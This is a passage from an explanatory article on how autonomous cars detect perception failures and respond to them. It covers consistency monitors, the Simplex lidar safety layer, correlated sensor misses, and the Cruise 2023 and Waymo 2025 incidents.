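Their alternative design, Daruma, tests every channel's plan against every channel's description of the road. Three channels give nine combinations, and the software estimates the collision risk of each over the next few seconds. Driving on would hit the child in two of the three descriptions, so both plans to continue have a high risk, while the plan to stop has a low one. The software combines these risks with ordinary fault alarms into a safety score for each channel, and an arbiter gives control to a channel with a good score. The car can keep driving when a simpler monitor would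 have stopped it at the first disagreement.

Fu and colleagues have not tested Daruma in simulation or on the road. They acknowledge that a channel which is often wrong can make the whole system worse, for instance by reporting an object that isn't there and making every good plan look dangerous. They write that the car must brake or hand over control when all channels have the same weakness. But if all of them miss the child, every plan looks safe in every channel's description, so the comparison does not trigger braking.

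### Camera against lidar in Clausthal

Aslam and colleagues, at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, built a monitor for a simpler question: whether two channels agree about the area the car is about to enter. It works in five steps:

1. The monitor calculates a region of interest around the car from its speed, steering angle, size and ability to brake. The region extends in the direction of travel.
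2. The camera channel and the lidar channel each supply a list of objects, with the class, width, height and distance of each object and the time of the measurement.
3. The monitor deletes every object outside the region. If both lists are then empty, it reports that they are consistent.
4. It compares the remaining objects in pairs. Two objects match if their differences stay below thresholds that engineers set through a hazard analysis.
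5. If an object still has no match when a time limit runs out, the monitor reports an inconsistency. The time limit is necessary because the two sensors do not deliver their data at the same moment.

The region matters because detectors often disagree. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, which contain 187,544 labelled objects. For 31% of the objects, one detector found the object and the other missed it. This is nearly ten disagreements per frame, most of them about objects that the car could ignore. Comparing the detectors only on nearby objects would not solve the problem, because they also disagreed on 24% of the objects within 10 m.

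The Clausthal researchers tested their monitor on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car in a laboratory. They placed a wooden dummy where the lidar channel detected it and the camera channel did not. The monitor reported consistency when the dummy was outside the region and an inconsistency when it was inside. In the third test, both channels detected a traffic light inside the region, and the monitor reported consistency. These results show that the logic works as intended, but three stationary scenes don't show how many misses the monitor would catch in traffic or how often it would raise a false alarm.

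Both channels in this test also used the same type of detector, YOLO Nano, and took their distances from the lidar camera. If that camera greatly overestimates the distance to a pedestrian, both channels list her outside the region. The monitor then deletes her from both lists and counts the two empty lists as agreement.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to a full-size car. Several neural networks now produce object lists, and a voter excludes any network whose list deviates too far from the others. A separate anomaly monitor looks for scenes unlike the training data. If it finds one, the car is supposed to switch to a fallback channel that uses no machine learning. The fallback clusters lidar points and fits a simple shape to each cluster, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian.

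The researchers tested both monitors with a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, the car approached a box with a picture of a car on it. The camera network classified the box as a truck, while the lidar network recognised no vehicle. One monitor detected the conflict as the box entered the region, and the car made an emergency stop. In the other test, a person lay on the ground in the car's path. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the network with recordings of that encounter, it recognised the person and the alarm no longer sounded.

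This is good evidence that the parts run on a real car, but it does not show how well they protect anyone. The paper reports no rates, the monitors were tested separately, and the switch to the fallback has not yet been validated. Only two networks ran in the car, so neither could outvote the other. With three, requiring a majority to confirm each object would discard a pedestrian detected by only one network. That is acceptable if the car stops at the same moment, but dangerous if it excludes the "inconsistent" network and drives on.

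### Checking the list against raw lidar points

A complete second channel needs another detector and a fast computer to run it. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues at Intel Labs developed a check that needs less computing power and has no neural network (*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, 2021). It divides a 100 m by 100 m area around the car into cells half a metre wide. Each lidar point raises the probability that its cell is occupied, unless the point comes from the ground or from something the car can pass under. If that probability exceeds 0.8 and no object on the main system's list covers the cell, the main system has probably missed something. If an object on the list covers no occupied cell, it is probably a false detection.

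The check does not need to classify objects, so unusual ones are no harder for it to handle. The same is true of the verified backup detector in Perception Simplex, which can also brake the car. On a real street, the check would have to exclude walls and hedges, which also fill cells but do not appear on a list of road users.

A companion check relies only on each object's history. It uses the object's last position, speed and heading to calculate where the object should be a moment later, and raises an alarm if it appears somewhere else. It also flags impossible movements, such as acceleration or braking beyond 7 m/s².

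The researchers inserted wrong positions and speeds into correct object lists, mostly in a simulator, and counted how many of these errors the checks caught. Their earlier work examined missed objects, using a version of the grid that needed much more computing.

| Inserted error | What caught it | Smallest error caught reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Object constantly too far away | Lidar check | 0.7 m, or 0.4 m with smaller cells |
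| Speed briefly wrong | Motion history | 2 m/s |
| Speed constantly wrong | Motion history | 6 m/s |

The lidar check's detection rate for position errors levelled off at about 90%, both at a simulated junction and on real nuScenes recordings, because other objects blocked the lidar's view in the remaining cases. The check also cannot reliably detect when the system places an object too close to the car, although that error mostly makes the car more cautious.

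The check is weakest at catching constant speed errors. It catches them reliably only when they reach 6 m/s, though Buerkle and colleagues consider an error of 3 m/s large enough to be dangerous. Uber's software treated Elaine Herzberg as stationary while she walked at about 1.6 m/s, so this check would probably have accepted its estimate.

Together, the two checks take about 31 milliseconds on a low-power Intel Atom processor, a type that could meet the car industry's requirements for safety hardware. The motion check raised false alarms in fewer than 0.5% of cases. If a case means one object in one update, 30 objects updated ten times a second could produce up to 1.5 false alarms per second, so a car would have to wait for several alarms in a row before reacting.

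### Finding the channel that is wrong

A disagreement shows that at least one channel is wrong, but not which one. If the lidar detects a pedestrian and the camera does not, the camera may have missed her or the lidar may have produced a false detection. Braking is the safe response in either case, but to keep driving, the car must determine which channel is correct.

Antonante and colleagues infer which module is wrong from the pattern of several comparisons. Their smallest example has a lidar detector, a camera detector and a fusion module that combines their detections. The monitor compares lidar with camera, and camera with fusion. If at most one module is wrong, each possible case produces a different pattern of agreement and disagreement.

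| Module that is wrong | Lidar and camera | Camera and fusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | Match | Match |
| Lidar detector | Differ | Match |
| Camera detector | Differ | Differ |
| Fusion | Match | Differ |

The basic version of the method always chooses the smallest set of faults that fits, so when both comparisons fail, it identifies the camera detector as faulty. But suppose the lidar detector misses a pedestrian, the camera detector finds her, and the fusion module drops her because the lidar did not confirm her. Both comparisons fail again, and the method identifies the camera detector as faulty even though it was right and the other two modules were wrong.

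Comparing outputs is guaranteed to identify the faults only up to a certain number at once. Antonante and colleagues call a system κ-diagnosable if every possible pattern of comparison results shows exactly which faults are present, as long as there are no more than κ. They give conditions for this when a comparison between two outputs always fails if only one is wrong, but may pass if both are. With N possible faults, κ can be at most (N − 1)/2. At least κ comparisons must cover each fault, and the comparisons must link enough different parts of the system. With three outputs, κ can therefore be at most 1. If two of them make the same mistake, they look like a correct majority, and more comparisons between the same three outputs do not help. A system needs at least five outputs to identify two wrong ones.

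For Apollo, the researchers compared the outputs of camera, lidar, radar and fusion in all six pairs. They tested each pair for missing or invented objects, for wrong positions and for wrong classes, which gives 18 tests for 16 possible faults. If every test fails whenever something it checks is wrong, the system can identify any five faults. That number falls to three if a test can pass when everything it checks is wrong, and to zero if a test can pass whenever anything it checks is wrong.

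Their test for missing objects can pass even when an object is missing, because it only compares the number of objects on the two lists. If the camera misses a pedestrian but reports an object that isn't there, the numbers match, so the guarantee is of little use in practice. The best results came from a probabilistic method that learns how often each test is wrong.

That method's accuracy of about 93% overstates how well it finds faults, because most of the 16 faults are absent at any given moment and each one it correctly leaves out counts toward accuracy. On single snapshots, it found 67% of the faults that were present, and 85% of the faults it reported were real. A crude rule that always attributed the fault to the sensor considered less reliable reached 92% accuracy. For deciding whether anything was wrong, an alarm at any failed test was right 89% of the time, compared with 77% for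 the probabilistic method. A car that only has to decide whether to slow down can use that alarm.

The researchers then tested the method on a scene it had not been trained on, in which a deer crosses the road. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. At 8.4 m/s, the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten further runs with different light and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before impact, and there were no false alarms.

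For a few metres of the original approach, however, the alarm stopped. The deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, and the lidar detector missed it, just as the camera detector did. The two lists matched because neither included the deer. A monitor that also used earlier detections could have covered that gap, because a deer that was on the road a moment ago is probably still there.

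Memory can also help decide which sensor is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the current scene from earlier ones and the car's own movement. If the radar matches the prediction and the camera does not, the camera is more likely to be wrong. But earlier mistakes carry over into the prediction, so it cannot reveal a pedestrian whom both sensors have missed from the start.

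### One in a million, or one in 20,000

Suppose two channels each miss one object in 1,000, and the car reacts if either detects something. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Now suppose 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both. These shared misses occur at a rate of 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The remaining misses coincide by chance about 0.9 times in a million. Both channels therefore miss about 51 objects in a million, or about one in 20,000, roughly 50 times the rate for independent channels.

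The rule for combining channels matters as much as the channels themselves. The Tesla that crashed near Williston was designed to brake automatically only if its camera and radar agreed that there was an obstacle. Under that rule, two independent channels that each miss one object in 1,000 together miss almost two in 1,000. Braking when either channel detects an object avoids this increase, but the car then also brakes for false detections from both.

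A single cause can make several perception channels fail at once. A van can hide a pedestrian from every sensor on a car. Heavy rain blurs camera images and scatters lidar pulses. Two networks trained on the same recordings may both lack examples of wheelchair users. Equipment faults can also be the cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* points out that a calibration fault can shift positions throughout the system while each sensor appears to work normally, and that frozen or delayed frames corrupt the data before the channels are combined.

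Training the networks separately does not remove the problem. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained image classifiers with different data, designs and starting values. Even the most diverse networks made errors with a correlation close to 0.6, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they always fail together. For two channels with the same miss rate p and correlation ρ, the joint rate is

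p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.6, both channels miss the same object about 600 times in a million, so the second channel catches only 40% of the objects the first one misses. The researchers could train the correlation down to zero, but this made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of the same three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively, but the errors were still far from independent. These were small academic tasks, and the correlation between a real camera and a real lidar may be quite different.

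The nuScenes comparison is more realistic. The camera detector missed 53.6% of all labelled objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If those misses were independent, both detectors would have missed the same 21.3% of objects, but Cao and colleagues found that both missed 31.2%. The rates are high because the count includes distant and mostly hidden objects and treats a badly placed box as a miss. Some of the overlap arises because distant objects are hard for both detectors to find.

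The dependence remained at close range. Within 10 m, the camera detector missed 19% of all objects but 33% of those that the lidar detector had missed. A second channel was still well worth having, because the lidar detector found 72% of the nearby objects that the camera detector missed. The camera detector helped most with small objects. It alone found 14% of pedestrians and 17% of traffic cones, compared with 3% of trucks.

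Independence would also greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. To show with 95% confidence that two channels jointly miss fewer than one object in a million, developers need about 3 million objects without a joint miss. If they could assume independence, they would only have to show that each channel misses fewer than one in 1,000. About 3,700 objects without a miss would be enough for each channel, by Gottschalk and colleagues' formula.

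But the independence assumption needs testing too. A shared cause behind 5% of misses is fairly easy to detect, since a test with 100,000 objects would contain about five joint misses, compared with the 0.1 expected if the channels were independent. A shared cause behind only 0.1% of misses would double the joint rate to two in a million, and detecting it again takes millions of objects. Somebody also has to label those objects by hand or with another sensor, because comparing the two channels' object lists can't reveal a pedestrian that both missed.

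## Perception Simplex: a simpler detector that can brake the car

Testing whether two neural networks miss the same objects takes millions of labelled examples. Developers could avoid much of that work by replacing one of the networks with a detector simple enough that engineers can calculate in advance what it will detect. Such a detector would be too crude to drive the car, but it could detect solid objects ahead and brake the car when the remaining network has missed one.

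### The Simplex idea

Engineers call this design Simplex. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha and describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the simple one and gains the features of the capable one.

Sha illustrates the idea with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one they can prove correct. The fast program sorts the list, and a small verified checker confirms that the result contains the same items in the right order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The final result is correct even if the fast program has faults.

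Steering and braking commands are harder to check because there is often no single right answer. A Simplex monitor therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a simpler backup controller that uses control laws from the older 747. The complex main controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the backup can handle. Similarly, a car should always be able to stop before it hits something.

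### A smaller task for the detector

Bansal and colleagues applied this idea to missed obstacles in Perception Simplex. A complete driving system such as Apollo drives the car, while a separate safety layer runs a lidar detector with no neural network.

Perception Simplex first reduces the detector's task to what the car needs to avoid a collision. The safety layer does not classify objects, and it uses height only to decide whether the car fits underneath. It represents each obstacle as a line that the car must not cross, drawn on the road at the obstacle's nearest point. The car may brake unnecessarily if the detector places the line too close, but it may brake too late if the line is too far away, so the design needs a strict limit on how far away the line can be misplaced.

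The detector can also ignore an object completely hidden behind another, because a car that avoids the nearer object avoids both. This reasoning holds for traffic behind a wall, but not for a child who runs out from behind a parked van.

### Which obstacles the lidar can detect

The safety layer uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering:

1. A spinning lidar sends out laser beams stacked at fixed angles. In each direction, the algorithm starts with the lowest beam and assumes that it hits the road.
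2. It calculates the slope between each measured point and the next one up. The slope is near zero on a flat road and near 90 degrees on the back of a car.
3. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one point to the next, the algorithm treats that point and those above it as part of an obstacle.
4. It groups the obstacle points into separate objects and filters out noise.

Because the beam angles are fixed, engineers can calculate which obstacles the algorithm will detect. It always detects an upright obstacle that two neighbouring beams hit. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the slope up from the last point on the road must exceed 10 degrees. The beams spread apart with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller. Bansal and colleagues summarise this as

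y ≥ ax + b

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. They calculated that the 64-beam lidar in Waymo's public dataset can detect obstacles half a metre tall at up to 75 m.

Suppose a simpler lidar can detect an obstacle only if it is at least 1 cm tall for every metre of distance. It can detect a 75 cm obstacle from 75 m away, but a person lying on the road, perhaps 25 cm high, only from 25 m. To protect that person, the car must drive slowly enough to stop within 25 m. Someone therefore has to choose the smallest obstacle the system must detect, and Bansal and colleagues leave that choice to regulators.

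The calculation also depends on three conditions:

- Every beam that hits a solid object within range returns a measurable signal. Smoke, fog, dust and rain can prevent this, as can extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle is wide enough for the beams to hit it, which means about 17 cm at 75 m for Waymo's lidar.
- At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle. For Waymo's main lidar, this excludes anything closer than 6.7 m, although extra lidars mounted lower on the car can cover that area.

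Bansal and colleagues extend the model to sloping roads, raised obstacles and small measurement errors. But their proof covers only separating obstacles from the road, not the grouping and filtering in step 4. A noise filter could in principle remove a real obstacle, so the complete detector still needs testing.

### When the car brakes

The safety layer compares the obstacles it detects with the network's list of objects whenever either one changes. If an object on the list covers an obstacle, the safety layer does nothing. Otherwise, it calculates where the obstacle could move in the time the car needs to stop, and brakes if the car's planned path crosses that area. It is also supposed to keep the car slow enough to always stop in time.

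Comparing the lists keeps the simple detector from interfering when the main system already knows about an obstacle. But it also means that the safety layer releases the brakes once the network detects the obstacle, even if the car then hits it. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, hitting a deer may be better than causing a more serious crash with another vehicle, and the safety layer cannot make that judgement.

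Perception Simplex would probably not have braked for Elaine Herzberg, because Uber's software had detected her and only failed to predict her path.

### How far ahead the detector must work

If the conditions above hold, Perception Simplex guarantees that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle of at least the chosen height, even if the network misses it. The guarantee also requires working brakes, data that arrive on time and a speed below a calculated limit. It covers obstacles moving away from the car too, but not those crossing its path or approaching it.

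The speed limit depends on the stopping distance:

d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the car's speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is its deceleration. At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the car travels 10 m before it starts to brake and about 33 m while braking. The detector must therefore reliably detect obstacles from more than 43 m away.

Suppose its reliable range is 50 m:

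| Speed | Delay | Braking | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 43 m | Stops in time |
| 20 m/s | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 53 m | Hits the obstacle at 23 km/h |
| 20 m/s | 0.5 s | 3 m/s², on a slippery road | 77 m | Hits the obstacle at 46 km/h |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 90 m | Hits the obstacle at 79 km/h |

Driving 50% faster more than doubles the stopping distance because the braking part grows with the square of the speed. At the speed of the Tesla in Williston, a car would need about 108 m to stop.

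Solving the equation for speed gives the highest speed at which the guarantee holds for a detection range d:

v = √((at)² + 2ad) − at

For their simulations, Bansal and colleagues calculated a speed limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) for obstacles 0.75 m tall, assuming strong braking of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds. That implies a reliable range of about 21 m, although the simulated lidar had a nominal range of 100 m. The assumed delay is too short, since the safety layer's computing alone took up to 0.048 seconds in their measurements. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the limit falls to about 47 km/h.

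With a better lidar that has a reliable range of 75 m, the same delay and braking allow a speed of about 98 km/h. Bad weather lowers the allowed speed. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A lidar that reaches 100 m in clear air would then reach 10 m in haze, which allows about 30 km/h, and 1 m in dense fog, which allows little more than walking pace. The car must also detect the haze before it can apply the lower limit.

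### Tests with missed obstacles

Bansal and colleagues first tested the lidar detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. After they excluded objects that were too close or posed no risk of collision, 7,565 labelled obstacles remained. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 to the detector's output and flagged the other 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected those by eye and concluded that the detector had missed none. In 153 cases they attributed the flag to an inaccurate label, and in the other ten, the detector had split one vehicle into two boxes.

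If the 7,565 obstacles were independent, this result would put the miss rate below about one in 2,500 with 95% confidence. But the same vehicles appear in successive frames, so the evidence is weaker than that.

The team then ran 2,400 simulations in which a car controlled by Apollo approached a stationary vehicle. The starting speed ranged from 5 to 40 m/s and the starting distance from 10 to 100 m. In a third of the runs, Apollo drove normally without the safety layer. In another third, the car braked from the start, which gave the best result braking could achieve. In the rest, the team removed the stationary vehicle from the object list that Apollo sent to the safety layer.

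At starting speeds below the calculated limit, the safety layer had as few collisions as immediate braking. Some collisions were unavoidable even with immediate braking, since a car travelling at 15 m/s cannot stop within 10 m. Above the limit, the safety layer had more collisions than immediate braking. These results support the speed calculation, but they do not show how many collisions the safety layer prevented, because there were no runs with a missed vehicle but without the safety layer.

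In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in another simulator with a different driving network. They replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road, so the car behaved as though the network had missed a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it in all ten runs with the network alone and stopped in time in all ten with Perception Simplex.

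### Unnecessary braking

In the same study, Perception Simplex also stopped the car unnecessarily. When the researchers moved the missed obstacle into a neighbouring lane, where the car could pass it safely, the network alone completed all ten runs. Perception Simplex completed only one, because its safety layer had no information about where the lanes were and stopped the car in the others.

The new version, Synergistic Simplex, completed seven. It gets lane positions from the neural network and brakes only for missed obstacles in the car's own lane. For an obstacle in the next lane, it releases the accelerator without braking.

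Engineers normally keep a network's unverified output out of the safety layer because a wrong output could disable the protection. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if the safety layer uses only information that neither affects obstacle detection nor depends on it. They also assume the lane positions are correct. But their driving network finds lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so one unfamiliar scene could make it get both wrong. If the network misses an obstacle and its lane positions put that obstacle in the wrong lane, Synergistic Simplex might only release the accelerator when the older version would have braked. The paper's formulas give a higher risk in that case, which Bansal and colleagues treat as outside the guarantee.

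Synergistic Simplex can also tell the planner where the missed obstacle is, so the car can steer around it instead of stopping. In a separate test with a planner that could use this information, the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

None of these tests measures how often the lidar detector would make the car brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. The original paper compares speeds with and without the safety layer in only one scene with no inserted fault, where a car starts at 1 m/s and passes an obstacle in the next lane. The safety layer caused some extra braking but had little effect on speed. A developer would need to know the false-braking rate over many thousands of kilometres before allowing such a system to brake hard.

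Unnecessary braking has already contributed to crashes. In April 2024, motorcycles rear-ended two Zoox test vehicles that had braked harder than necessary. One vehicle braked for a cyclist alongside it or in the adjacent lane, and the other braked because its software wrongly predicted a collision. Zoox later changed the software and issued a recall.

### From a small rover to a robotaxi

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the Simplex idea on a small rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. A neural network steered the rover along a corridor, while a separate lidar monitor limited its speed near obstacles and stopped it if one came too close. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 0.1 seconds. The network and the monitor shared a computer, but software isolated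 them so that a fault or cyberattack on the network's side could not disable the monitor.

Even in this simple setting, the researchers had to limit false alarms. The corridor was only about 2 m wide, so they made the safety zones at the sides smaller than those in front to avoid stopping the rover too often.

Zoox uses a related design in its robotaxis. According to Zoox (2026), a separate collision check has its own perception and algorithms and can intervene if the main system plans an unsafe path. The Next Web (2026) describes this as unusual. A Zoox job advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer*, mentions both geometric algorithms and deep learning in the perception for its collision avoidance system. The check may therefore recognise more than Perception Simplex can, but the deep learning parts are much harder to verify. Zoox's published safety framework gives no figures for how often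 the check intervenes or how many collisions it prevents.

### What a stopping guarantee leaves out

An obstacle that suddenly enters the car's path may leave too little distance to stop. With the same delay and braking as before, a car driving at 50 km/h needs 23 m to stop, so it would not reach the woman who stepped out 40 m ahead. If she had stepped out 15 m ahead, the car would have hit her at about 35 km/h. It could have stopped in time only if it had been driving at about 39 km/h or less.

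The car has to detect an approaching object from farther away than a stationary one, because the object is also closing the gap. A car travelling at 20 m/s takes 3.8 seconds to stop, and in that time a vehicle coming towards it at 10 m/s covers another 38 m. The car would have to detect that vehicle about 82 m away to stop before they met, and even then the other vehicle might hit it. Perception Simplex can brake in such cases, which may reduce the force of the crash, but it cannot steer out of the way.

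Many driving mistakes also involve no missed obstacle. A red light or a police officer's hand signal can require a car to stop on an empty road. If a Waymo car failed to stop for a school bus while its own lane was clear, Perception Simplex would not brake until a child came into the lidar's view.

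## Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in the 2025 power cut: what happens after a failure is noticed

An alarm protects people only if the car, or somebody supervising it, responds in a way that makes the situation safer. Perception Simplex relies on hard braking, which suits a solid object close ahead. Hard braking may not help when the alarm is about fog or a disagreement between sensors, and it can itself cause a crash.

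### What a car can do after an alarm

The mildest response is to slow down, which delays the car by only a few seconds if the alarm is false. The car can also enter a degraded mode, in which it keeps driving but lowers its top speed, stops changing lanes or uses a simpler perception channel. In their 2026 design, Aslam and colleagues add a remote control centre for problems that the car cannot solve by changing channels or stopping. An operator can change the driving mode, trigger an emergency stop, steer the car remotely or send somebody to it.

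A level 3 car can prompt its user to take over. If the user needs ten seconds to put down a phone, look up and understand the traffic, the car travels 167 m in that time at 60 km/h, the limit for BMW's traffic-jam system. A handover can therefore deal with fog that the car detects early, but not with a pedestrian who steps out 40 m ahead, because a car at 50 km/h reaches her in about three seconds.

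The user may also fail to respond. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), a definition from the British standards body, gives this as one reason for a car to bring itself to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. This action is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. ISO 23793-1:2024 classifies these manoeuvres for automation levels 3 to 5, according to the standards retailer iTeh Standards. The two simplest are a straight stop and a stop within the lane, and others end on the shoulder.

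### Why stopping at once can be dangerous

Suppose a car travelling at 108 km/h brakes at 6 m/s² because of a false alarm, with another car 30 m behind it. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, the cars collide about four seconds after the alarm, with a speed difference of 32 km/h. If the first car slows at 2 m/s² instead, the driver behind can stay more than 20 m away by braking at 3 m/s², but if the first car comes to a stop, it is still stationary in a motorway lane.

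Engineers call a system fail-safe if it switches to a safe state when something goes wrong, as a lift does when its brakes clamp the rails. A fail-operational system keeps working well enough to finish what it is doing, as an airliner must because it cannot stop in the air. Aslam and colleagues write that today's automated driving systems are mainly fail-safe, with emergency braking as a typical response. They argue that future systems must be fail-operational, because a car at motorway speed may be unable to reach a safe state immediately and a level 4 car cannot rely on a driver.

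A longer manoeuvre needs perception for longer. Stopping from 108 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 15 seconds and 225 m, and to move to the shoulder the car must also detect traffic beside and behind it. If a camera has failed, a separate lidar channel may be good enough for this. But if the car has only one description of its surroundings and that description is wrong, the manoeuvre can be as dangerous as the original failure.

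### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 6 m. She survived with severe injuries. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the collision from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent's report is heavily redacted in places. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

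The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, the woman began crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane but stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Woman enters the crosswalk | 9 km/h |
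| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 22 km/h |
| −4.8 | Predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision | Increasing |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | 28 km/h |
| −2.0 | Robotaxi stops tracking her continuously | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 | Software sends braking and steering commands | 31 km/h |
| 0 | Robotaxi hits her and registers a side impact | 30 km/h |
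| 0.23 | Left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | Robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath | Up to 12 km/h |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The robotaxi had several chances to avoid the first impact. It kept accelerating while the woman was in its lane because its software predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. The software had the paths of both the woman and the Nissan but did not consider that they might collide. Exponent found that the robotaxi would have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. That would have left little margin, since stopping from 30 km/h within 6.6 m requires braking at about 8 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay.

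Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so in ISO's terms the cause was again a functional insufficiency.

### Why the car moved again

By the time of the impact, the software was no longer tracking the woman as a pedestrian. But it detected something in the road ahead, assumed it might be a vulnerable road user and braked hard. This protection partly worked, but it came too late to prevent the collision.

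According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), separate collision detection software then decided whether the robotaxi should pull over or stay put, based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over is reasonable after another car scrapes the robotaxi's side, because it clears the lane and lowers the risk of a second crash.

The subsystem estimated the point of impact partly from the objects that the software had tracked just before the collision. The software had tracked the woman only intermittently, and at such close range the car's body largely hid her from the lidar. The subsystem classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent also found an error in the car's estimate of its position, which contributed to the car moving on.

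The manoeuvre meant to reduce risk relied on the same wrong description of the scene as the steps before it. The software had braked because the obstacle might be a person, but it did not account for that possibility when it moved the car. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

The car stopped because of a measurement that did not depend on its list of objects. The woman's body held the car back, so its left front wheel spun at perhaps 32 km/h while the car moved much more slowly. About two seconds later, the software responded to the wheel slip by entering a degraded mode and slowing the car to a stop. Otherwise the car might have dragged her for up to 30 m.

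### Could remote staff have prevented it?

Cruise had remote staff in Arizona, but the car stood still for only a twentieth of a second before it moved again. Fortune (2024) reports that by the time a three-second video reached the staff's screens, the car had already begun to pull over. The staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the pedestrian.

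Koopman argues that the car should have established where every vulnerable road user was, including under the car, and waited for approval from remote staff before moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also describes waiting for approval as a way to avoid the dragging entirely. A waiting car blocks a lane, however, and another vehicle may run into it. San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for stranded cars obstructing traffic, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged a design that moved off quickly. But collisions are rare, so a rule to wait after each one would seldom block a street.

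The company also responded slowly to what its staff had witnessed. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no indication that Cruise or its contractors did. Cruise first classed the event as a minor collision, and its crisis team did not receive a clear message about the dragging until more than six hours after the crash. Cruise kept its fleet on the road, and its first report to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later.

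Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driverless systems. The remedy was an update to the collision detection subsystem, and Cruise stated that an updated car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars and planned to install it in driverless cars before they returned to service. Cruise had gone out of business by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, so we don't have a long driving record to show how well the remedy worked.

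Cruise estimated that, with the old subsystem, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the formula for test mileage, developers would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that the rate was lower. They could have tested this case far sooner by placing a dummy under a car and checking that the car stayed still.

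### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Torres (2025) reported the next day that Waymo cars had stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. The main problem seems to have come after detection, although a photo caption in that report describes a Waymo car as unable to detect the traffic lights.

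Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars drove through more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. Sometimes, though, a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for a reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

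Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours, but from about 5 p.m. requests far exceeded the usual level and answers took longer. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park its cars or return them to the depot.

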